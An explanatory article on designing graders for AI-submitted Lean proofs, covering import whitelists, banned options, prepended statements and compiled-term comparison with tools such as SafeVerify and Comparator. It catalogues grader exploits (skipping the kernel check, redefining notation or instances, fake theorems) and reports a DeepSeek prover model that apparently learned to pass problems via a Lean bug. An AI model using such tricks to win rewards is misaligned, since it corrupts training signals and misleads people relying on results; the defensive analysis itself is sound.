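# Import whitelists and pinned theorem statements in graders of AI-submitted proofs

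## What a proof grader checks and what the submitter controls

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics as code, in enough detail for a machine to check every step. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Metz recounts in *Cyber Defence* that Leonardo de Moura invented it at Microsoft more than a decade ago as a tool for human programmers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom now publish Lean proofs that their AI systems wrote.

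A proof grader is a program that decides whether a submitted proof counts as solving a given problem. The problem setter writes a trusted copy, a file with the theorem statement and an empty proof. The submitter, usually an AI system, sends back its own files, called the submission. The grader has to accept or reject the submission without a human reading the proof, because current proofs are too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and published roughly 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Even running the check can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes examining Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. Compilation ran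 out of memory and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

### One theorem, from text to compiled file

Take a small problem and a submission that solves it:

```
import Mathlib

theorem target (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) : 4 < n * n := by
  nlinarith
```

The statement is everything from `theorem` up to `:=`. In it, n is a natural number, `h` is the assumption that 2 < n, and the claim is that n × n > 4. The proof follows `by`. The trusted copy is the same file with `nlinarith` replaced by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

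Lean's parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree, using a grammar that users can extend. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that users may define new syntax in any command and use it from the next command on.

The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core type theory, a much smaller language in which everything is explicit. The text `4 < n * n` doesn't specify which ordering or multiplication is meant, so the elaborator searches type class instances, which tie a symbol such as `*` to a particular operation on a particular type. Here it finds the usual order and product on the natural numbers, and the statement becomes that for every n of type `Nat`, a proof of 2 < n yields a proof of 4 < n * n. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so proving the statement means producing a term of its type.

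A tactic is a program that constructs a proof term while Lean processes the file. The one here, `nlinarith`, comes from the library Mathlib. It multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that yields the goal. Over the integers, it can get from 2 < n to (n − 2)(n − 2) > 0, which rearranges to n·n > 4n − 4, and 4n − 4 is more than 4 because n is more than 2. The resulting term consists of nested applications of library lemmas. A person could also prove the goal with a shorter, handwritten term, using a lemma that multiplies two strict inequalities. Applied to h and h, the lemma gives 2·2 < n·n, and 2·2 computes to 4.

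Tactics are one kind of metaprogram, which is any code that runs during compilation and can read or change Lean's state. A command elaborator, for example, can change the environment in which later commands run and perform arbitrary input and output on the machine. The Xena post describes compiling Anthropic's code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on a computer.

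The kernel, a small C++ program, then checks whether the proof term has the type that the elaborated statement describes under the rules of the logic. It does not search or resolve ambiguities, because the elaborator has already done both. If `nlinarith` had a bug and built a wrong term, the kernel would reject it, and the Lean manual accordingly states that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". He argues that soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component never building a bad term, since an attacker can bypass that component.

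After Lean processes the file, it saves the resulting environment to a compiled `.olean` module file. The environment contains all the declarations, as well as side tables such as the simplifier's rules. Another file that imports `target` loads this saved environment without rerunning the original commands.

Lean parses, elaborates and checks each command, and updates its state, before it reads the next one. When it reaches the line that begins `theorem target`, it has already run every line above, which the submitter may have written.

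### Imports, axioms, options and attributes

An import loads another file's contents. Plain imports are transitive, so importing a file also makes available everything that file imports, directly or indirectly (Lean Language Reference, *Source Files and Modules*). A whitelist whose only entry is `Mathlib` therefore admits a library of 2.5 million lines and everything it imports. In Lean's newer module system, by contrast, a module passes an import on to its own importers only if it marks the import `public`.

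An import can bring in notation, type class instances and tactics as well as theorems, and it can also run code. The Lean Language Reference's *Foreign Function Interface* specifies that functions with the `init` attribute run if and only if someone imports their module. An import whitelist therefore controls which imported code the grader may run as well as which mathematics a submission may cite.

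An axiom is a constant that an author postulates instead of constructing. Lean puts no restriction on which proposition it asserts, and the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows an axiom that asserts a falsehood and a theorem, 2 = 5, that follows from it at once. Ordinary Lean mathematics rests on three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related elements become equal when one passes to the quotient by the relation.
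- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a type is not empty, one may obtain an element of it.

The placeholder `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, in place of the missing proof. The command `#print axioms target` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas, so a `sorry` in a supporting lemma appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

A grader that requires an exact list of axioms, rather than any subset of a permitted list, can reject an unchanged proof when Lean changes version. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-theorem file about even remainders for which Lean 4.35.0 reports `propext` and `Quot.sound`, and Lean 4.36.0 also reports `Classical.choice`, though nobody had edited the file. The newer release no longer had the library instance that Lean had used before, so Lean's search found another whose proof uses choice.

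Options are named settings that change Lean's behaviour for all or part of a file. Most are harmless. Setting `pp.match` to false, for instance, only affects how Lean displays terms that involve case distinctions. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives `debug.skipKernelTC`, short for "skip kernel type checking", as its example of code that clearly serves only to circumvent the system. Both options are set with the same `set_option` command, so a grader that allows one and refuses the other has to check the option's name.

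Attributes are annotations on declarations that take effect at compile time, in the definition of the Lean Language Reference's *Attributes*. The common `simp` attribute adds a theorem to the rules that the simplifier tries. Others matter to a grader because Lean keeps two forms of a definition, a logical one that the kernel reasons about and a compiled one that the machine runs. Three attributes put other code in the place of a definition's compiled form:

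- `implemented_by` tells the compiler to use a different Lean function. The documentation of Lean warns that nothing checks the two for equivalence.
- `extern` tells compiled code to use a C function as the implementation. Here too the kernel sees only the logical definition.
- `csimp` replaces one function with another on the strength of a proof that the two are equal. It affects only code that Lean compiles afterwards, according to the compiler documentation of Lean.

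These attributes are logically harmless for `target` because the kernel checks the proof term by its own rules and never runs the compiled code. They can be harmful if the proof uses native computation, because a tactic such as `native_decide` runs compiled code and the answer enters the proof as an axiom.

### Three questions, and why a clean build settles none of them

A grader must check that the submission proves the same statement as the trusted copy, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. In May 2025 Jason Rute sketched a tool for checks like these on the Lean community's public chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). It would report the axioms behind each declaration and check that a named declaration has the same type in the candidate and reference files. Rute did not want the tool to rely on `#print axioms`, which he regarded as user-interface code that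 might have bugs.

If a careful human wrote the file, compiling it in Lean without errors mostly covers these checks. The example shows why that isn't enough when the author is untrusted.

When Lean compiles a submission, it does not compare the theorem statement with the trusted copy. A file in which `target` concludes `2 < n` instead of `4 < n * n` still compiles. A file can also compile if it keeps the setter's text exactly but gives `<` or `*` another meaning a few lines earlier. A submission can state a different theorem without any intent to deceive. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but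 someone who checked only whether the code compiled would not have noticed.

A Lean build also accepts unproved assumptions. A `sorry` produces only a warning, and Lean allows axiom declarations, so a submission that postulates the conclusion of `target` as an axiom compiles.

The kernel check has a different problem, because the message that a build succeeded comes from a process in which the submitter's own code has been running. The kernel normally checks every new declaration before it enters the environment, but the manual acknowledges that a metaprogram can add unchecked ones through low-level functions, and an option can turn the check off. Rute remarked in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that some non-proofs then under discussion would apparently have passed Mathlib's automatic checks on Lean 4.9.0, though not its human review. In August 2025, Niels Voss told a newcomer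 in a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2025) that "Lean is not secure against adversaries", but recommended `#print axioms` as good enough for practical purposes. Both the warning and the recommendation seem right for a newcomer.

No grader can determine whether the trusted copy expresses the intended mathematics. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is trivially false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the author forgot to exclude it. Such mistakes are easy to find in a two-line statement but much harder to find in the Hodge conjecture, for which one proposed Lean statement relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes the related point that Lean may accept an AI system's "translation" of a wrong informal argument, since the system can change the meaning until the code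 compiles. This is a reason not to trust the informal argument, but it doesn't affect the formal theorem, which is all a grader certifies, provided a human has checked the statement.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference classifies proof attempts by what the user needs protection against. It calls an attempt honest if the goal is to create a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and attributes, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual puts all AI-generated proofs that no human has reviewed in the malicious category.

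An AI system may well have no intent to deceive, but training by reward can still teach it to exploit a grader. In reinforcement learning, which Metz describes as trial and error, the system produces many attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When a grader supplies the score, the system learns to produce files that the grader accepts. On an easy theorem like `target`, those are nearly always proofs. On a hard theorem, real proofs may be so rare that in thousands of attempts the only accepted file is one that happened to exploit a gap in the grader, such as an option the setter forgot to forbid. That file earns the same reward as a proof, so training reinforces it in the same way, and after enough repetitions the system behaves as a determined attacker would.

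The argument above does not show how often this happens with current systems. The Xena post sets out several tests for AI-written Lean and reports no reason to believe that OpenAI's files would fail any of them. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry` and passed the kernel because of a bug. De Moura's account does not describe what Kumar had asked the system to do, so the case is better evidence that AI systems can help exploit a kernel bug than that they are inclined to. The ability alone is probably enough to concern a grader's designer, because a grader inside a training loop faces a very large number of attempts, and one reachable gap can spoil the reward signal.

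### The manual's ladder of checks

The same chapter of the manual lists the available checks from weakest to strongest, and each one adds to the protection of those before it.

| Check | What it adds | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick marks in the editor, or a build with no errors or warnings | Catches an unfinished proof or a `sorry` in the theorem itself, and honest bugs in tactics | Library authors are honest and have used no unsound axioms |
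| `#print axioms` | Catches `sorry` and custom axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | Library authors are honest |
| `lean4checker --fresh` | Catches declarations that a metaprogram added without a kernel check, and bugs in how Lean handles the kernel's state | The `.olean` files are well formed; nobody has tampered with the machine or with the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator with an external kernel | Catches actively malicious proofs, and bugs that affect some kernels but not all | The trusted copy is right, the sandbox holds, Comparator's own code is correct |

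At every level one also trusts that Lean's logic is sound and that the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means.

lean4checker reads the declarations stored in a compiled module file and sends them through the kernel again. This would expose `target` if it had been added to the environment without going through the kernel. However, lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the `.olean` file it reads, and by then the submission's code has already run on the checking machine. The Lean Language Reference recommends the tool for routine automated testing, as protection against bugs and a deterrent to simple attacks.

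Comparator, which the manual calls the gold standard, keeps the submitter's code separate from the check. It builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof and compares the statement with the trusted copy. According to the guide chapter *Trust*, a tactic needs no trust, however complicated it is and even if it is compiled, because it can only produce a term that a kernel will check. Without an export, one must also trust the parser, the elaborator and the other parts of Lean outside the kernel. With several independent kernels, the chapter says, one relies only on their having no soundness errors in common.

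The manual classes every unreviewed AI proof as malicious, yet says that Comparator should only be necessary in high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and unaligned AI. A mathematician trying out a single AI-written lemma may reasonably stop at `#print axioms`, but that is not enough for a grader whose verdict carries a prize or a training reward, because the reward makes it worthwhile to search for gaps.

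In October 2026, part of the strongest check became available in Lean itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced `lake check`, a command in version 4.35.0 that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. The `--paranoid` flag adds four more kernels. Anyone with a Lean project can now thoroughly check that its proofs are valid, but the command can't check that they prove the intended theorem, because it has no trusted copy of the statement for comparison. A submission that proves `2 < n` under the name `target` instead of the assigned theorem would pass all five kernels.

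## Checking the source text: allowed imports, banned options and a prepended statement (to spring 2025)

Many early graders for Lean worked on the submission's text and on the messages that the compiler printed. They did not inspect the declarations that Lean had stored. For the problem `target`, such a grader keeps the import line and the statement up to `:=` in a template, and the submitter sends only the proof, `by nlinarith`. The grader then takes four steps:

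1. It searches the submitted text for forbidden words such as `sorry` and `axiom`, and rejects the submission if it finds one.
2. It writes a file that consists of the fixed imports, the official statement and the submitted proof.
3. It compiles the file with fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib, usually under a time limit.
4. It rejects the submission if the compiler reports an error or warns that a declaration uses `sorry`.

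The most obvious weakness of checking only that a file compiles is that a submitter can prove a different statement, such as `2 < n` in place of `4 < n * n`. Prepending the statement prevents this because the grader writes that line itself.

Two small anonymous projects describe almost exactly this design. ProofGarden's *How a submission becomes Accepted* describes a form that sends only a problem number and a proof. The server removes comments, searches the rest for forbidden words and inserts the proof into a fixed template. RSI-Bench's *Formal Maths* describes a benchmark task whose grader adds fixed imports and the official statement to the submitted proof, rejects forbidden constructs and compiles the result with Lean 4.9. The grader runs the compiler with few privileges.

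Codewars' *Lean* documents the programming-exercise site's setup for the older Lean 3. The solver writes a complete file, `Solution.lean`. The setter supplies `Preloaded.lean`, with any shared definitions, and `SolutionTest.lean`, with the tests. The project must build without errors or `sorry`, and the solution must compile within 20 seconds. Solutions may use classical axioms, and the page refers anyone who objects to them to other proof assistants.

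The best-documented early case is Code with Proofs: the Arena, a website for coding problems with formal specifications. Users submit a function and a proof that it meets its specification. When GasStationManager (2024) announced the site in *Code with Proofs*, its grader looked only for `sorry` warnings and compiled the function separately so that its text couldn't comment out the theorem below it. Within a day, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and the Lean contributor Eric Wieser had both broken the check on one problem. Buzzard recalled a similar site for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, that paid bitcoin for proofs until people found hacks and took all its funds.

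### What each restriction protects against

Lean accepts import lines only at the top of a file and treats them as syntax errors anywhere else. A grader that writes the top of the file itself therefore doesn't need to filter imports. Fixing the imports prevents a submission from loading a file that contains a convenient axiom or gives `<` a new meaning, and from choosing which modules run initialization code.

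The Arena was more permissive. At first it inserted `import Mathlib` by default, but it later dropped this because a new checking script made the wait too long, and it let problem setters import narrower libraries. Submitters could add their own imports. The system moved every line that started with `import` to the top, where Lean expects imports, but did not restrict what could be imported. A whitelist would have restricted this, although one that contains only Mathlib still allows the metaprogramming tools that Mathlib's own tactics use.

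Bans on options mainly target `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check. Rute (2025) described the danger for AI training in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion of a checker from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. A model that receives feedback that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel could learn to disable the kernel, and if it did so rarely enough, its developers might never notice.

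Yet a grader that bans every use of `set_option` will reject good proofs. In May 2025 Lean users examined proofs that DeepSeek had published from its theorem-proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The file they discussed most has the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` near the top, which removes Lean's limit on the work done for each declaration. In the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang (2025) opened, David Xu reported that one proof timed out because he had commented this line out. Another user, RexWang, tried the files on Lean 4.19.0 and found 73 failures, 7 of which he could fix by raising a different limit, `maxRecDepth`. Allowing only the few options that proofs need is safer than banning the dangerous ones, because a new release of Lean can add options that nobody has reviewed.

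Leni Aniva, who works on Pantograph, another interface to Lean, suggested adding an option that would forbid new axioms for the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the kernel lean4lean, replied that this would work until the model learned to set the option to false. If a submitter can turn off a protection from inside the file, the grader still needs to filter out text that does so.

Attributes matter most in problems where the submitted function has to run. With `implemented_by`, a submitter can prove a theorem about one function and have the machine run another. Wieser gave GasStationManager an example of a function that provably returned at least 2 but printed 0. The developer planned to ban the attribute by scanning the text. For a pure theorem like `target`, the ban helps only if the grader accepts native computation. A filter may also need to cover attributes that register new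 elaborators, because these can change how Lean reads a statement.

Commands and keywords make up the rest of a typical list. A grader that lets submitters write more than a single proof would want at least these:

| Text on the list | What the ban is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| `sorry`, `admit` | A proof with a gap |
| `axiom` | Assuming the conclusion, or something that implies it |
| `notation`, `syntax`, `macro`, `elab`, `instance` | A new meaning for the setter's symbols or keywords |
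| `unsafe`, `partial` | Functions exempt from the usual checks, such as one that has the right type but never finishes |
| `noncomputable` | In a coding task, an "answer" that an axiom says exists but that no program computes |
| `#eval`, `run_cmd`, `initialize` | Programs that run on the grader's machine during compilation or import |

The line for `noncomputable` shows how hard it is to restrict what code means by checking which words it contains. GasStationManager wanted to stop a submitter from "finding" a Nash equilibrium of a game by citing its existence. Wieser pointed out that the keyword is a poor guide to what the machine will run if `implemented_by` can replace the code. Bolton Bailey warned that banning the axiom of choice from function definitions would be too strict, because much of Lean's basic machinery assumes it.

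Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, objected more generally that a text scan for `implemented_by` was easy to subvert. Because Lean's syntax is extensible, a forbidden construct can take effect without its usual name appearing in the file. GasStationManager (2024) reported in *Progress Report #1* that users of the Arena could even redefine the word `theorem` so that it no longer required a proof. Extending the list of banned words makes such tricks harder, but no finite list can cover every name a submitter might invent.

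### The same line can state different theorems

A prepended statement guarantees that the grader's characters appear in the file. It does not by itself guarantee what they mean, because the elaborator interprets each line using everything above it. The line `theorem target (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) : 4 < n * n` can turn into several different theorems:

| What stands earlier in the file | What the line then claims |
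|---|---|
| Only the setter's imports | If n > 2, then n² > 4 |
| Notation that makes `<` mean "at most" | If n ≥ 2, then n² ≥ 4 |
| A local instance that makes `*` mean addition | If n > 2, then n + n > 4 |
| A declared variable that adds the assumption 1 = 0 | If 1 = 0 and n > 2, then n² > 4 |

All four claims are true, so each has a correct proof that the kernel would accept, but only the top row is the problem the setter posed.

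Notation takes effect while Lean parses the line. A local instance takes effect later, during elaboration. The parser still reads `*` as multiplication, but the elaborator normally tries the most recently declared instance first, so the same characters and syntax tree produce a different term. Lean's `variable` command declares an assumption for use in several theorems, and `include` adds it to later theorems that don't mention it. If the added assumption is false, any conclusion becomes provable.

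The `autoImplicit` option can matter too, because it determines what Lean does with an undeclared name in a statement. If the setter had forgotten `(n : Nat)`, Lean would report an error with the option off, but with it on, Lean would add `n` as a variable without warning and infer its type from context. The full statement of `target` declares every name, so the option makes no difference there.

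A theorem statement can also change meaning by accident when it is copied into a file with different `open` commands, which let an author use short names from a namespace. Under `open Nat`, `sqrt 2` is the integer square root, which rounds down to 1, while under `open Real` it is about 1.414.

David Xu posted a more dramatic example in Jiang's thread, a file in which Lean accepted a proof that √2 = 2. Earlier lines made the square root function's name refer to a function that returns its input unchanged, so the theorem meant only that 2 = 2. A grader that searched the file for the official statement would have found it, even though its meaning had changed.

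These substitutions can't happen in the strict template, where the submitter supplies only what follows `:=` and so can't add text above the statement. They become possible when a grader allows such text. The Arena had to allow it because a specification theorem mentions the submitted function, so Lean must read the function first. Theorem provers have a similar need. Frederick Pu noted in the same discussion that some models write useful lemmas before the main proof, and asked for a feature to stop them from overriding existing notation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 partly avoids the need by stating its intermediate steps inside the proof.

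A setter who wants to allow lemmas can define the proposition under a name in a separate file that Lean compiles first, such as Codewars' `Preloaded.lean`. Notation introduced later can't alter the stored term, but Lean still parses the last line, which claims to prove the named proposition, using whatever grammar the submission has set up. A test file that imports the solution also imports its global notation. To be sure that the submission proves the intended proposition, the grader has to inspect the term that Lean produced.

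### Harmless text that a filter rejects

Word lists can also reject valid proofs. A plain search for `sorry` would reject a proof containing the comment "sorry for the long case split". ProofGarden avoids this by removing comments before searching, but that creates a smaller problem. Lean allows comments inside comments, and comment markers can occur inside quoted strings, so the program that removes comments has to follow the same rules as Lean. If it removes too much, the search may miss text that Lean will run.

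Names can also cause false matches. A search for the letters "axiom" would find `Classical.axiomOfChoice`, a theorem in Lean's standard library that adds no new axiom when cited. A search for `partial` would find Mathlib's `partialSups`, which concerns the running maxima of a sequence. Matching whole words avoids both mistakes. It doesn't help when an honest author introduces a local notation or instance to keep a long proof readable, because the filter has correctly found a banned construct and the ban itself is too broad.

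The tactic `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that could apply to the current goal. When none closes the goal, it can fill the gap with the same placeholder that `sorry` uses. A filter for `sorry` misses this because the word doesn't appear in the file. Banning `apply?` as well would catch it, but in principle also rejects proofs where the search succeeded.

A setter may reasonably prefer strict rules, because accepting a non-proof can mean awarding a prize by mistake, while rejecting a correct proof wastes some of its author's time. The choice is harder in AI training, because each false rejection trains the model to avoid something correct.

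### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the errors that Lean did not print

The last step of a text-based grader is reading the compiler's messages, and this step failed publicly in spring 2025. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), Ren, Shao and colleagues described training with Lean 4.9.0, in which a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous model, told the Lean community that the previous model's checker relied on warning messages and that the new model's checker should use the same mechanism.

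In Lean up to version 4.12.0, certain faulty proofs caused Lean to drop a theorem without printing an error. Because there was no error message, DeepSeek's checker counted some of these theorems as solved, although Lean's kernel had never accepted them and Lean had never stored them.

A reader, Wang Jingting, found the mistake within a day or so of the release, after trying the model and noticing that two proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three wrong proofs. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems mostly from school-level competitions. The other two were for PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Both came from the smaller of DeepSeek's two models, which has 7 billion parameters (7B), while the larger has 671 billion.

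InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, as saying that the discussion suggested that "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". This turned out to be much too pessimistic for the larger model:

| Result in the first version of the paper | What later checks found |
|---|---|
| miniF2F test set: 217 of 244 solved | No wrong proof |
| miniF2F validation set: 222 of 244 solved | One wrong proof |
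| PutnamBench, larger model: 49 of 658 solved | All 49 proofs valid, but two of the formal statements were wrong; 47 of 657 after correction |
| PutnamBench, 13 further problems from the 7B model | Several relied on the fault |

The miniF2F findings come from volunteers who rechecked the published files. George Tsoukalas, the maintainer of PutnamBench, announced the corrected figure of 47 in Jiang's thread in June 2025, after running all 49 proofs through SafeVerify, a checker that compares compiled files. The figure dropped from 49 because two formal statements contained slips that made the problems much easier than the originals, not because of the missing error messages. No check of the proofs could have revealed those slips. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, from a rival team, also gives DeepSeek's record as 47.

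DeepSeek published its own correction in a revised paper that summer. According to GasStationManager's summary, the revision acknowledges that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, so the two models' combined total of 62 no longer holds. Ren and colleagues had originally presented the 13 extra solutions as an unexpected sign of skill that the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. In the table for the miniF2F validation set, one row changed from 18 solved out of 18 to 17.

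Thomas Zhu, who traced the fault, at first thought the model had triggered it by coincidence rather than learned to cheat. He changed his mind because the 7B model used an odd construction that happened to trigger it. Rute had wondered why the model hadn't used the trick more if it could solve everything. It occurs once among the 439 published miniF2F solutions. Aniva guessed that training had not gone on long enough for the model to settle on it. The most likely explanation is probably that training had rewarded some chance uses of the trick and the habit had begun to spread in one of the two models.

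Lean's developers and its users disagreed about who was at fault. In the thread that Zhu (2025) titled *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Morrison called it a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug, since nobody could use the apparent theorem to prove anything else. She argued that any AI pipeline or grader should verify that the theorem it credits is in Lean's environment. Rute answered that Lean should supply a robust, easy grading tool, because people would otherwise be lazy and not use one. Both points are valid, since the missing test was simple but several standard checks had also missed the fault. A normal build succeeded, and lean4checker reported no problem because there was no stored theorem for it to examine.

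Lean 4.13.0 restored the missing messages. Zhu found a remaining variant in later versions, which the developers repaired in 4.20.0-rc3.

### The tricks known by October 2025

By October 2025 Rute could list six kinds of exploit that he knew of. Most leave at least some trace in the source text, but two need not:

| Kind of trick | What a text filter can do about it |
|---|---|
| Local instances that change what a statement's notation means | Ban instances above the statement, or allow no submitted text there |
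| The option that skips the kernel check | Ban it by name |
| Misuse of native computation | Ban the tactics that use it, if the list is complete |
| Metaprograms that change keywords or add fake theorems | Ban the usual commands, though others can be defined |
| Making Lean fail in such a way that it never stores the theorem | Very little, since the text can look like an ordinary proof |
| A fault in `#print axioms` that hides an axiom | Very little, for the same reason |

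The fault in `#print axioms` came up during the DeepSeek investigation. In Lean 4.19.0, the command could report that a theorem used no axioms even when its proof contained `sorry`. Wieser had just proposed an axiom check for lean4checker. In Wieser's thread, *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (2025), Zhu warned that SafeVerify collected axioms with the same unreliable function.

When Lean 4.9.0 dropped a theorem without a compiler error, `#print axioms` reported that the theorem didn't exist. When Lean 4.19.0 hid an axiom from `#print axioms`, the compiler still printed an error. Zhu noted that a grader requiring both a clean build and a clean list of axioms would have caught both faults, but he called this an ad hoc solution that might fail on the next bug.

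### Where a source scan still helps

Scanning the source remains useful for catching `implemented_by`, `extern` and `noncomputable`, which are difficult to detect in compiled files, according to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in Lean's package index. The page suggests banning them in the source where the use case calls for it, and gives the Arena's grader as an example. Carneiro had explained the difficulty in the Arena discussion. The compiler substitutes the replacement code without recording that it has done so, and with `extern` one can't even tell which Lean functions the foreign code calls.

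Another advantage of a scan is that it happens before the submission's code runs. Reservoir lists code-execution attacks among the things that SafeVerify does not check. A filter can reject an undisguised `#eval` before it runs, but only a sandbox protects the machine from a disguised one. In training, where most attempts fail anyway, rejecting an obvious `sorry` early saves a compilation.

Ten days after its launch, the Arena moved the decision about the theorem to a script that examined compiled files. Its developer planned to keep the text scan for `implemented_by`.

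## Comparing compiled declarations with a trusted copy (May to October 2025)

Once Lean has compiled a file, a grader no longer has to infer from the text what a theorem states. The compiled module file holds the statement as the elaborator produced it, with each symbol spelled out as the library function it stands for. For `target`, it looks roughly like this:

```
∀ (n : Nat), @LT.lt Nat instLTNat 2 n →
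  @LT.lt Nat instLTNat 4 (@HMul.hMul Nat Nat Nat (@instHMul Nat instMulNat) n n)
```

`LT.lt` is the "less than" relation, and `instMulNat` is the instance that ties `*` to ordinary multiplication of natural numbers. Lean also expands the numerals, which are shortened here. The changes that let one source line state four different theorems are all visible in this term. A local instance that makes `*` mean addition appears by name in place of `instMulNat`. Notation that makes `<` mean "at most" produces `LE.le`. A declared assumption such as 1 = 0 adds another arrow.

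A person who asks Lean to display the theorem may miss the change, because Lean translates the term back into notation first. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) pointed out that a theorem stated with a redefined `+` passes a build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and that `#check` and `#print` still show the usual symbols. A program that compares stored terms would catch the change, but it needs a second term for the comparison. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread on 3 May 2025, Yury Kudryashov said that Mathlib's automatic checks did not check statements because they had no second term.

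### Rute's proposal for an official checker

Rute posted his proposal four days later. Besides the axiom report and the comparison with a reference file, he wanted the tool to recheck proof terms in a trusted kernel, and he wanted the Lean FRO to maintain it as the standard. Someone would have to write the reference independently of the solution and ideally inspect it as a term. The tool also had to allow for axioms beyond the standard three, because some legitimate work needs them, such as some problems in the benchmark CombiBench.

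He listed three uses, from the easiest to support to the hardest:

- The setter fixes a theorem, and the submitter may add any lemmas, definitions and metaprograms on the way to proving it.
- The setter leaves a definition blank as well, as in a competition problem that asks for an answer or a coding task that asks for a function.
- A large project contains many unproved lemmas, and the checker confirms that a theorem follows from those lemmas without any new gaps.

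Rute would tolerate a tool that sometimes rejected a valid proof, but not one that accepted an invalid proof. If the tool ever accepted one, he wanted the FRO to treat this like a kernel bug, even if the fault lay elsewhere in the tool. He also asked for a specification, so that other people could write their own versions and Carneiro's lean4lean project could produce a formally verified one.

Carneiro doubted the basic design, because Lean doesn't handle two environments well when neither extends the other. He preferred to store the proposition under a name, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, and have the kernel confirm that the submitted proof has that type. This needs almost nothing new and avoids a reference theorem that ends in `sorry`, which a careless checker might let a submission cite as its proof. Rute replied that people don't usually train models on theorems whose whole statement is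 a single name. A problem that leaves a definition blank would also have to pack the definition and its theorem into one object, which he thought would quickly become awkward. Carneiro agreed that his version wasn't great and handled some very general definitions badly.

Chris Bailey, another participant, objected that the proposed uses had less in common than Rute assumed. A full replay suits a high-profile result, but it is too slow for a training loop or a website of programming exercises. Rute accepted this and suggested several levels of checking, with fast checks first and slow ones for final results. If a slow check rejected something that a fast one had accepted, there would be either a bug or a way to exploit Lean. This seems the most useful idea in the exchange, since a developer can apply it to whatever checkers exist.

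Two tools already did much of what Rute wanted. One was an autograder by Rob Lewis, and the other was SafeVerify, the checker behind the Arena.

### How SafeVerify compares two files

SafeVerify takes two compiled module files, one made from the trusted copy and one from the submission. In an early version of GasStationManager's program, the check runs as follows:

1. It reads the trusted copy's compiled file, loads the modules that the file imports, and replays the file's own declarations through the kernel. It records every theorem and definition, with the axioms behind each.
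2. It does the same with the submission, and stops with an error if the kernel refuses a declaration.
3. It rejects either file if a definition in it is marked `unsafe` or `partial`.
4. For each recorded theorem or definition, it looks for a declaration of the same name in the submission and requires the same kind. A theorem can't match an axiom, for instance.
5. It compares the types. For a definition it also compares the values, unless the version in the trusted copy depends on `sorry`.
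6. It collects the axioms behind each matched declaration and rejects any that are not among the standard three.

The submission may contain as many extra lemmas and definitions as its author likes.

The last three steps use the replayed environment instead of the one that the submission's code helped build. This largely answers Zhu's earlier worry that SafeVerify collects axioms with the same function as `#print axioms`. In Rute's thread, Carneiro explained that the function reports axioms correctly as long as the kernel would have constructed the environment it examines. Zhu agreed that the known fault did not invalidate SafeVerify, and later added that he had misunderstood how the tool works.

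If the setter runs SafeVerify on `target`, the program records a theorem from the trusted copy with the type shown above and the axiom `sorryAx`. An honest submission that uses `nlinarith` gives a theorem with the same name and type, and its proof uses only standard axioms, so the program finishes without an error. If the submission proves `2 < n` instead of `4 < n * n`, the replay still succeeds because the proof is valid. The name and kind also match, but the types differ, so the program stops at the type comparison. With the verbose flag, it prints the expected and actual types side by side.

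The current version sorts failures into categories, which Reservoir lists. Applied to `target`, they work out like this:

| What the submission contains | SafeVerify's result |
|---|---|
| The original statement with a valid proof | Accepted |
| A theorem `target` that concludes `2 < n` | Theorem type mismatch |
| The original text, below a local instance that changes `*` | Theorem type mismatch |
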